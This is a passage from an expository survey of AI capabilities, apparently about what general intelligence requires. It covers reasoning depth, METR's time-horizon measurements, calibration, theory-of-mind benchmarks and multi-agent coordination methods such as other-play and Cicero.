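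Whether these failures matter for AGI depends on whether models may use tools. Shojaee and colleagues think they should not, and compare a model that uses code to a student who wants software to do the integrals in a mathematics exam. Excluding tools makes sense for studying what happens inside the network. But people also use paper and computers for long calculations, and there is no reason to forbid them in a definition of AGI based on ability. Tools mostly solve the collapse with depth for problems that a model can turn into a program, but not for a long legal argument or a diagnosis, which may also take 20 steps and can't be run as code.

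### Changed wording, numbers and pictures

A model that has only memorized types of question should do worse when the surface details of a problem change. In 2024 a team at Apple changed the numbers in school mathematics problems, and every model they tested did worse. This weakness has since become much smaller. *CombEval* (2026) retold counting problems, such as how many ways some objects can be arranged under certain rules, as stories. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 82% to 80%, while GPT-5.5's rose from 93% to 95%. Adding more nested operations still lowered every model's score, including GPT-5.5's, so deep nesting seems to be a more lasting problem than wording.

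Presenting a problem as a picture instead of text is another kind of surface change. Models did much better on Raven's Progressive Matrices when they received the puzzles as text, which led Khoja and Hiscott to blame perception. They also cite an engineer who enlarged ARC puzzles without changing their logic and found that models' scores dropped sharply. People would hardly notice the difference, but doubling a grid's width and height quadruples the number of cells, so a model that receives the grid as text has four times as much to read. Some of the difficulty that Khoja and Hiscott attribute to perception may therefore be the difficulty with long inputs that Al-Negheimish and colleagues measured.

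The perception explanation still seems mostly right for these puzzles, because the logic stayed the same while the scores changed. It also predicted that scores would rise as vision improved, and on part of a spatial reasoning test they rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o to 70.8% for GPT-5; people scored 88.9%. These results are all from 2025 or earlier. The explanation is weaker for tests such as IntPhys 2, where a model has to both recognize an object and predict what it will do.

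### Problems without a verifier

Nearly all the progress described above depended on being able to check answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs hard questions, enough computing power and a reliable verifier to learn this kind of reasoning. Their results show that the benefit can be narrow. One stage of R1's training, which rewarded correct answers to reasoning problems, raised the AIME score from 59% to 74%, but a score for how often judges preferred the model's general responses rose only from 50% to 56%. The last stage added rewards from a model trained on people's preferences, and the preference score rose from 62% to 88% while the AIME score hardly changed. Developers can therefore train for qualities that no program can verify, but the model learns to give the responses that judges prefer, which may not be the best argued.

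Checking only the final answer can also miss bad reasoning. Al-Negheimish and colleagues examined 84 cases at depth 22 in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered that a statement could not be proved. Its reasoning summary identified the missing fact in only 34 of them. In 21 cases the summary wrongly named a provable fact as the missing one, and in the rest it gave a vague explanation or none. A verifier that checked only the yes-or-no answer would have rewarded all 84 equally. The full reasoning is private, so the summaries may leave something out.

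The lack of a verifier most limits abduction and causal reasoning. The invoice agent can test its theory about London time by changing the code and running it again. A shop manager whose sales fell in March might blame the weather, a new competitor, higher prices or a bad advertisement, but cannot rerun March without one of them. A model can check the arithmetic and look for shops that had the same weather but no new competitor, which rules out some explanations. If it proposed fifty explanations, the right one would probably be among them, but so would many plausible wrong ones, and the manager would still have to decide whether to lower prices without knowing which was right.

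## Planning and self-correction over long tasks

Small errors add up in long tasks, as they do in long chains of reasoning. Suppose an agent moves a company's customer records to a new database in 100 steps and gets each step right 99% of the time. If it never repairs a mistake and any mistake spoils the result, it succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 99.9% accuracy per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

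Repairing mistakes helps as much as avoiding them. If the agent fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and it again succeeds about 90% of the time. But it also has to leave correct work alone. If it spoils 1% of its correct steps by trying to fix them, about 1.1% of all steps end up wrong, and the job succeeds 33% of the time, slightly less often than with no checking.

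A good plan includes points where the agent can check its work. Suppose a job has 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If it can test the work only at the end and must start over after a failure, it needs 2.7 attempts on average, or 273 steps. If it tests the work after each of ten equal stages, each stage succeeds 90% of the time and the agent repeats only the ones that fail, for an average total of about 111 steps. This assumes that the tests catch every mistake and that the agent can undo a failed stage. It can restore a database from a backup, but it can't take back 5,000 wrong invoices already emailed to customers.

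### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of performance on long tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organization pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which has this form:

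*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%. For *p* to be 80%, (*t* / *h*)^β must be 1/4, so if β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and a person who knew it well might finish much sooner. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem and the agent has to remember what it has tried.

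| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
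| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The figure for o1 comes from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The other values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which published them in January, before a March correction lowered recent values by up to a fifth. In the January figures, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024.

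The later values are much less certain. Of the 228 tasks, only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on five of those. The other lengths are estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 also solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few failures to show where its limit was. Lee reports that David Rein of METR has stressed how noisy the result is. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is only a lower bound.

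Two statistical studies help show which parts of the trend to trust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the apparent progress between GPT-4 and o1 was within this easier range.

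*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November 2026, reports results from new tests that include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

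### Whether the risk of failure stays constant

The philosopher Toby Ord looked for a simple rule behind METR's results. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, he suggested that an agent might run the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate would then fall in the same way as a radioactive substance decays:

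success rate = 2^(−*t* / *h*)

The 50% horizon *h* is the half-life of an agent's success rate. The agent completes half the tasks of length *h*, a quarter of those twice as long, and an eighth of those three times as long. We would expect this pattern if a task consisted of many steps, each equally likely to end the attempt.

The formula predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 50% horizon of 16 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours. METR's measured value is about 3.1 hours, though the writer Ramez Naam gives it as 4. If the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the predicted value is even further above the measured one. The test is imperfect, however, because METR reads both horizons from one fitted curve, so the 80% value depends partly on the shape METR assumed for the curve.

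Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the assumption of constant risk in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible formula to METR's data:

success rate = 2^(−(*t* / *h*)^*k*)

With *k* = 1, this is the same as Ord's formula. With a smaller *k*, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. On tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon, the success rate would be 6% with constant risk (*k* = 1), 20% with *k* = 0.6, and 31% with the human value. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore do better on very long tasks and the agent on very short ones.

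OpenAI's figures for its own research work provide a separate test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents complete tasks without help. Tasks in the longer group take people about twice as long as those in the shorter one, so each formula can predict the second success rate from the first:

| Month in 2026 | Measured, 2 to 4 hours | Predicted for 4 to 8 hours, constant risk | Predicted for 4 to 8 hours, *k* = 0.6 | Measured, 4 to 8 hours |
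|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 5% | 11% | 13% |
| October | 46% | 21% | 31% | 35% |

Falling risk fits much better in both months, although the longer tasks may also have involved easier kinds of work.

It isn't clear why the risk falls. An agent may make fewer mistakes once it understands a job, but Hamilton's estimates compare tasks of different lengths and don't record when each attempt went wrong. The same pattern would appear if the risk were constant within each task but higher in some tasks than in others. The agent would fail many of the riskier tasks even when they were short, and most of the long successes would come from tasks where its risk was low.

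METR's results for GPT-5 support this second explanation. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to its horizon. It always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin flip, six attempts at the same task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time. Many tasks are therefore consistently within or beyond the agent's ability, and long tasks are hard partly because they are more likely to contain something it can't do. Neither retrying nor reducing random slips will help with that.

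The choice of formula matters most for work that needs high reliability. If an agent's 50% horizon is 16 hours, its 99% horizon is 14 minutes under constant risk but 50 seconds with *k* = 0.6. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and predicts a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task today's agents can complete with 99% reliability.

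### Time horizons in real work

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's tests greatly overstate what agents can do at work. From the companies' published data, he estimates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes for Google's internal tasks and 16 minutes for OpenAI's, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. When he extrapolates METR's trend to current models, the horizons are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

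Part of the gap comes from how METR measures time. An expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, so the same task would count as much shorter inside OpenAI. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times, and the messiness of real work probably explains some of it. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did.

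METR's tasks make recovery unusually easy. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of them punish mistakes. An agent that breaks a program in a test environment can usually restore it and try something else. The tasks also don't involve other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. A high score therefore shows that an agent can finish long tasks when its mistakes are easy to undo, but it is weaker evidence that the agent could do jobs where one wrong email or payment does lasting harm.

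Naam's criticism applies more to the length of the horizons than to whether agents are improving. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months. Naam replies that its 80% horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. Both can be true, because an agent may succeed at more long tasks while still failing at some short ones.

### Knowing when an answer is wrong

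An agent can't repair a mistake it doesn't suspect, so repair depends on metacognition, which includes calibration. For example, 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated system gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Calibration can greatly reduce how much an agent needs to check. Suppose five of the 100 steps in the database job each have an 18% chance of going wrong, while the other 95 each have a 0.1% chance. The average is still about 1%, and without checks the job succeeds 34% of the time. An agent that knows which five steps are risky can check only those, and if it fixes any problem it finds there, its success rate rises to about 91%. An agent that is equally confident about every step would have to check all 100 to be sure of covering the same five.

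The opposite failing is confabulation, in which a model makes up an answer instead of declining to give one. OpenAI's 2024 SimpleQA test measures this with short factual questions that each have a single correct answer, and grades responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Counting only correct answers would give the same score to a model that answers 40% of the questions correctly and declines the rest as to one that answers 40% correctly and makes up the other 60%. A company could safely leave the first model to work alone on many more jobs.

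Common ways of scoring and training models encourage guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 on average by guessing and nothing by declining. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above:

*c* / (1 + *c*)

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident, and with a penalty of 3, when it is more than 75% confident. Developers can therefore discourage confabulation by changing the reward. But the model needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right, and too high a penalty will make it decline questions it could have answered.

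Tests of single facts don't measure whether an agent will notice at step 60 that it misread the request at step 5. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition. Many good benchmarks of other abilities are public, so models may have seen the questions in training. In a survey from August 2026, Akinrele and colleagues conclude that current systems have limited ability to recognize uncertainty, detect failures in their reasoning or reliably correct themselves. They say that apparent revisions in a model's chain of thought are often shallow and inconsistent. This may not hold for the newest models, because Belief-R, one of the tests they rely on, dates from 2024.

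Some evidence suggests that models can correct themselves without outside feedback. DeepSeek's first reasoning model learned to check its work during training, and its mathematics scores rose sharply, although checking was only one of several behaviors it learned. The evidence from longer problems is less encouraging. In Apple's Tower of Hanoi tests, models made illegal moves that a simple check against the rules would have caught. In long deductions, GPT-5.5 often reached the right conclusion while naming the wrong missing fact, so the final answer gave no sign of the error.

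OpenAI's agents have a similar problem. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes, and that people must spend considerable effort correcting them. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. A training run constantly produces measurements that show whether something is wrong, while bad code may look fine until someone uses it heavily. The two kinds of task differ in other ways too, but the results fit the idea that agents notice problems much better when something outside the model reveals them.

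### Whether models get stuck after a failure

Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks current models cope badly with failure, and has said he wouldn't call a system AGI until it could work itself out of difficulties. The Decoder quotes him as saying, "If they fail, you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly." He describes AI training as fragile and human learning as robust and self-stabilizing. His criticism covers both recovering from a failure during a task and learning from it lastingly, and the evidence on these two abilities is quite different.

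Models released earlier in 2026 often got stuck during a task. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.7 kept building on its false theory that a click teleported its character, even when nothing in the next level supported it. The tasks that GPT-5 failed on every attempt also show that starting afresh is often not enough. But those attempts were independent, so they don't show whether an agent that remembered its earlier failures would have done better.

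Later results count against the claim that models can't recover from mistakes within a task. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games, which require a player to test ideas and drop the wrong ones, but only when the harness preserved its reasoning between moves. So some of the apparent inability to learn from failure arose because the model had no record of what had failed. Progress on METR's long debugging tasks is also evidence that models can recover, since an agent can hardly complete these tasks without recovering from fixes that don't work.

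Tworek's claim is stronger when it comes to lasting learning, since an agent that corrects a mistake today may repeat it tomorrow unless the harness saves a useful note. His claim may also hold within a session when failure is hard to recognize. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations as part of its November tests, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. An agent debugging software gets an error message when a fix fails, but a model designing an evaluation gets no such signal, so it can submit a useless design without finding out that it needed to try something else.

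## Understanding other minds

At work, signs that something has gone wrong often come from other people and may be indirect. Suppose the invoice agent reports that it has fixed the dates, and an accountant replies that she sent out March's invoices yesterday. The agent should work out that those invoices probably have wrong dates, that she doesn't know this, and that she would want to know.

The main argument that general intelligence needs theory of mind is that teaching, nursing, selling and managing all depend on similar inferences about what people know, want and will do next. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties they list, which include social cognition, to be unable to do some real tasks that most people can do.

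### The false-belief test

The standard test of theory of mind in children dates from the 1980s. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. To answer correctly that she will look in the basket, the child has to predict her behaviour from a belief the child knows is false. A child who only reports where the marble is will say "the box". If Sally's belief were true, that child would get the right answer without thinking about her at all. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, writes that children acquire this ability between the ages of three and four.

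Now suppose Sally secretly watches through the window as Anne moves the marble. Sally knows it is in the box, but Anne thinks Sally still expects to find it in the basket. Asking where Anne thinks Sally will look tests whether someone can reason about a second-order belief, which is a belief about someone else's belief. People rely on second-order beliefs when they keep a secret, tell a joke or check that a colleague has understood them.

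### Inferring a goal from an action

Planning starts with a goal and looks for actions that would achieve it. Inverse planning starts with someone's actions and asks which goal would make them a sensible plan. Before language models, researchers often built theory of mind into computers in this way, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Baker and Saxe's 2011 work as an example of the Bayesian approach. It uses Bayes' rule:

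P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

P(goal) is the probability of the goal before the observer sees the action, and P(goal | action) is its probability afterwards. Suppose a colleague gets up and is equally likely to want coffee or the printer. She turns left, which she would do with probability 0.8 if she wanted coffee and 0.3 if she wanted the printer. The probability that she wants coffee is now:

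(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%

If her next step also has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, this rises to about 88%.

To get the 0.8 and the 0.3, the observer has to imagine having each goal and work out how to pursue it. Turning left might be the shortest way to the coffee but a detour to the printer. The colleague's beliefs matter too. If she thinks someone has moved the printer to the left, turning left is evidence that she wants to print. With ten possible goals and ten possible beliefs, the observer has to consider 100 combinations.

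The computation grows much faster when people reason about each other's reasoning. Suppose two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and each has ten possible actions. To choose well, one driver might consider the other's possible responses to each of her own actions, which makes 100 combinations. If she also considers his predictions of what she would do next, there are 1,000, and every further level multiplies the number by ten. Larger groups add more beliefs to track. Among five people, there are five beliefs about a fact, 20 beliefs about another person's belief, and 80 at the next level.

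One way to limit this is to assume that the other person reasons one level less deeply than oneself. People probably don't go many levels deep either. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) limits its tests to three levels of nesting because deeper reasoning is difficult even for humans.

### How language models passed and then failed

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass false-belief tests. In one of his stories, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag and cannot see inside it, reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that she believes the bag is full of chocolate, and correctly predicted that she would find popcorn when she opened it. Kosinski concluded that the best models performed about as well as nine-year-olds.

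Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then made small changes to the story, after which Sam should no longer have expected chocolate:

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's probability that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it contains popcorn | 97% |
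| Sam filled the bag with popcorn and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to Mark himself thinking the cat was still in the basket. In the story with the transparent bag, the model correctly predicted that Sam would be delighted to have found popcorn, but an accidental extra space in the prompt changed its prediction to chocolate.

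Ullman rejected Kosinski's claim that either models that pass these tests have theory of mind, or the tests don't measure it in children. A test can be good evidence about children because we have other reasons to think they reason about minds, while a machine might pass by learning the pattern of the test. Ullman compared this to a program that gets 100 simple multiplications right but fails at 213 × 261. Its average score would be 99%, but it has probably not learned to multiply.

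The version Kosinski published in 2024 used 40 new tasks written by a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2 with a total of 1,907 people. Both people and models were almost perfect on false-belief stories, including new ones. GPT-4 did better than people at understanding hints and irony, but worse at recognizing a faux pas. In one story, Lisa calls Jill's curtains horrible, not realizing that Jill has just bought them. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't give enough information. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4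 was right every time, so it could work out the answer but had been too cautious to commit to it.

The study also weakens Ullman's argument. The GPT models again did badly on altered stories like his, but so did people, who failed on half of the alterations. Failing an altered story therefore doesn't show that someone lacks theory of mind. People and models may both stick to a familiar script, or fail to consider what someone can see through a transparent container.

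### Stating a belief and using it

Later researchers asked whether models can use what they infer about people. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models and had people check them. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, after learning that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. A later revision of the study added GPT-5:

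| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Gu and colleagues report that people answered more consistently than the models across the three kinds of question. The third kind is slightly ambiguous, since buying mouldy crisps turns out badly whatever Mary knew, but that ambiguity can't explain the models' drop on the second. The models seem to have treated facts from the story as if the character knew them. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and GPT-4o predicted that her neighbour would keep away and alert animal control.

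Models often did much better when reminded of their own answer about what the person knew. The reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting the person's behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging it. Claude could use what it had inferred about the person's knowledge, but often didn't unless prompted. The reminder helped GPT-4o much less with judgments, on which it still scored only 42.2%.

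In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), models had to give characters particular beliefs without talking to them. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, a model can let him see her there, send him out, and then move her. The researchers also turned each task into a story with questions, and counted it as a pass only if the model answered all of them correctly. The results on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief work out as follows:

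| Model | Created the beliefs by acting | Answered all the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |

The first three models were much better at answering than acting, but GPT-5 was about equally good at both. The 40 people in the study scored above Claude Sonnet 4.5 but below GPT-5. This is a modest human standard, since Slater and colleagues recruited the participants online and only required them to pass two basic tasks of this kind first. GPT-5's success rate varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a military base, than people's did, although the setting should have little effect on a person's ability to mislead Liam.

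Juneja and colleagues placed agents in a simulated house, gave each different private information, and limited their messages. On the harder half of the tasks, Gemini Pro answered 63% of the questions about what its teammates knew but completed only 7% of the tasks. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 44% and 3%. In one failure, the only agent that knew which table to use sent its first message to a teammate it couldn't reach, then sent the wrong fact to a teammate it could reach.

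The researchers take these results as evidence of a large gap between stating beliefs and using them. But to create the harder tasks, they gave the task-writing program mostly examples of tasks that models had failed, which would tend to widen the gap. On the standard tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both measures, and Gemini Pro completed 39% of the tasks but answered only 27.5% of the questions. Together, the studies show that a good score for stating beliefs is a poor guide to how well a model will act on them, but they do not show that acting is always the weaker ability.

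### Conversations, silent coordination and video

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a conversational test in which models play characters and write down each character's thoughts before speaking. The thoughts record what the characters believe, want, feel and intend, so researchers can check another model's answers against them. Even strong models did worse than people, particularly on false beliefs. A broader test, *CogToM* (2026), gave 22 models, including GPT-5.1, more than 8,000 questions of 46 kinds and found persistent weaknesses in some areas.

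*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which two players must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one player plays a baker and the other a carpenter, and the words are "bread", "saw", "table" and "time". If each knows the other's role, "table" is a sensible choice because it has some connection with both. If only the baker knows both roles, she should choose "saw", since the carpenter doesn't know that she is a baker. If neither knows the other's role, they should ignore their own and choose "time".

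Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly every game of the first two kinds, while most of the 13 other models succeeded only 20 to 30% of the time when one player knew more. Even Gemini struggled in the third kind unless prompted to think about what the other player knew. In many failures, the model confused what a player knew with what both players knew, much as in the story of the snake. Gemini also wrote the scenarios, which may have inflated its score somewhat. All the players were models, so the results don't show how well people would do.

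MMToM-QA (2024) and MuMA-ToM (2025) use video and text, rather than a story alone, to test whether models can infer people's goals and beliefs. This is closer to daily life, but a low score could come from poor vision, as in tests of intuitive physics.

### Learned patterns or a working model of minds

One explanation for all these results is that models have learned how stories about beliefs usually continue. Ullman's altered stories and GPT-5's uneven performance across settings support this. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend using many different tests to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, as researchers do when studying animals.

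The other explanation is that models keep some record of what each person knows and use it to predict behaviour. GPT-5's success in moving characters around is good evidence for this, because it had to plan which events each character would see, and familiar story endings would have been little help. But Slater and colleagues caution that GPT-5 could still have used shortcuts, and that its success doesn't show that it works the same way people do.

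Some evidence also comes from inside networks. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) discusses work that looked for information about true and false beliefs inside models, using stories neuroscientists had written for single-neuron recordings in people. To show that a network uses such information, researchers would have to change its record of Sally's belief, as they did with the Othello board, and see whether it then predicted she would look elsewhere.

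The two explanations are compatible, because a network could learn a partial model of minds from text and use it only when the wording prompts it to. This fits the effect of the reminders on Claude 3.5 Sonnet better than either explanation alone. The newest models in these studies probably have a working model of other people's beliefs, but it is less reliable than a person's when nothing draws attention to what someone doesn't know. All the experiments predate GPT-6 Astra, which may be more reliable.

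### From stories to live interaction

A test story contains the relevant facts and little else, and the question specifies whose belief the model should consider. In the invoice example, the question would be whether the accountant knows that March's dates are wrong. The agent at work has to realize that this question matters while also dealing with code, time zones and a dozen other messages. The drop in scores on SimpleToM's later questions suggests that this is a large part of the difficulty, even with stories only two sentences long.

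The characters in a story also don't react to the model. A real accountant may get annoyed, misunderstand the agent's warning, or say that she has checked the invoices when she hasn't. Each reply is evidence about what she believes, and anything the agent says may change her beliefs. Even in Slater and colleagues' tests, the characters always went where the model sent them and had no goals. Passing those tests is better evidence than answering questions about Sally, but it doesn't show how well an agent can cooperate or bargain with people who are also trying to infer the agent's goals.

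## Cooperating, negotiating and learning with others

Other agents are harder to learn about than objects because they are learning too. Suppose two delivery robots keep meeting in a narrow corridor. They pass safely if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and otherwise they block each other. Each robot has learned to do whatever the other did last time. If the first goes left and the second goes right, they get stuck. Next time the first goes right and the second goes left, and they get stuck again. Each robot correctly learned what the other did, but the other has since changed its behavior in response to what it learned.

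The corridor also has two equally good conventions, keeping left and keeping right. Neither robot can choose between them by reasoning about the corridor alone, because a convention works only if both robots follow it.

### Self-play and strangers

Developers often train agents by self-play, in which one learning program controls all the players. If two robots must pass each other and one keeps left with probability *q*, the other succeeds with probability *q* by keeping left and 1 − *q* by keeping right. Both robots might start by keeping left 50% of the time, until chance raises *q* to 51%. Keeping left now works slightly better, so training makes it more common, and eventually both robots always do it. They never block each other, so their developer sees a perfect score.

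A second company's robots may have settled on the right in the same way. Robots from the two companies would then fail every time they met. If a job involved ten arbitrary choices like this one, two separately trained robots would agree on all of them about once in a thousand pairings.

Self-play works much better in chess than in cooperative games. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that when two players have directly opposed interests, suitable self-play algorithms converge on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, so the agent doesn't need to know its opponent's habits. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee, even with unlimited computing power, because a strategy that is perfect with one partner can be useless with another.

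Agents that cooperate well with their training partners can do badly with new ones, as the card game Hanabi shows. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, and they use a limited number of hints about colour and number to help each other play cards in order. The maximum score is 25. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that self-play agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners and only 2.52 with partners from separate training runs. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

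### Training for unknown partners

Hu and colleagues' solution, other-play, stops agents from relying on arbitrary labels. They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, but a stranger can't know which, so two strangers who both choose among the nine earn an average of 1/9, or about 0.11 points. Both should pull the lever worth 0.9, because it is the only one they can identify without having agreed on anything.

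To learn this, an agent maximizes:

average over φ of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here *J* is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, the training program shuffles the colours differently for each player. One player's blue may be the other's red, so giving blue a secret meaning no longer helps.

Other-play raised the average score with separately trained partners from 2.52 to 15.32. Agents that also learned to predict whether each card was playable reached 22.07, though this extra task alone raised self-play agents to 17.65. Twenty members of a board game club played one game with each type of agent, averaging 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting points, so its success with unfamiliar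 copies of the same design was a poor guide to its success with people.

Other-play cannot solve the corridor problem, because left and right are symmetrical and neither stands out as the 0.9 lever did. The robots would choose at random and succeed half the time. People usually manage by watching each other for a glance or a half-step to one side. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains agents to do something similar, by reading what their partner is attending to and settling on a shared choice during the game. Its method beat strong alternatives in three games, including a new version of Overcooked, in which players cook in a cramped kitchen and easily get in each other's way.

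Developers can also train an agent with many different partners. For the original Overcooked, Micah Carroll and colleagues built a model of human play from recorded games and trained an agent to work with it. DeepMind's Melting Pot tests how agents do in groups with unfamiliar members, for example when the group shares a resource that runs out if they take too much. But varied partners help only if they differ in ways that matter. Hu and colleagues trained a whole population of agents on Hanabi, and the agents still did badly with outsiders, since a population can develop a private convention just as a pair can.

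### Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. They negotiate in private before each turn, then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Meta's Cicero, which Bakhtin and colleagues announced in 2022, combined a language model with a separate planning system. It repeated these steps as it exchanged messages:

1. A model trained on human games predicts what each player will do, given the board and the conversations so far.
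2. The planner adjusts these predictions towards moves that would benefit each player, and chooses a good response for Cicero.
3. The language model writes a message that fits the moves Cicero intends to make and those it wants from the recipient.
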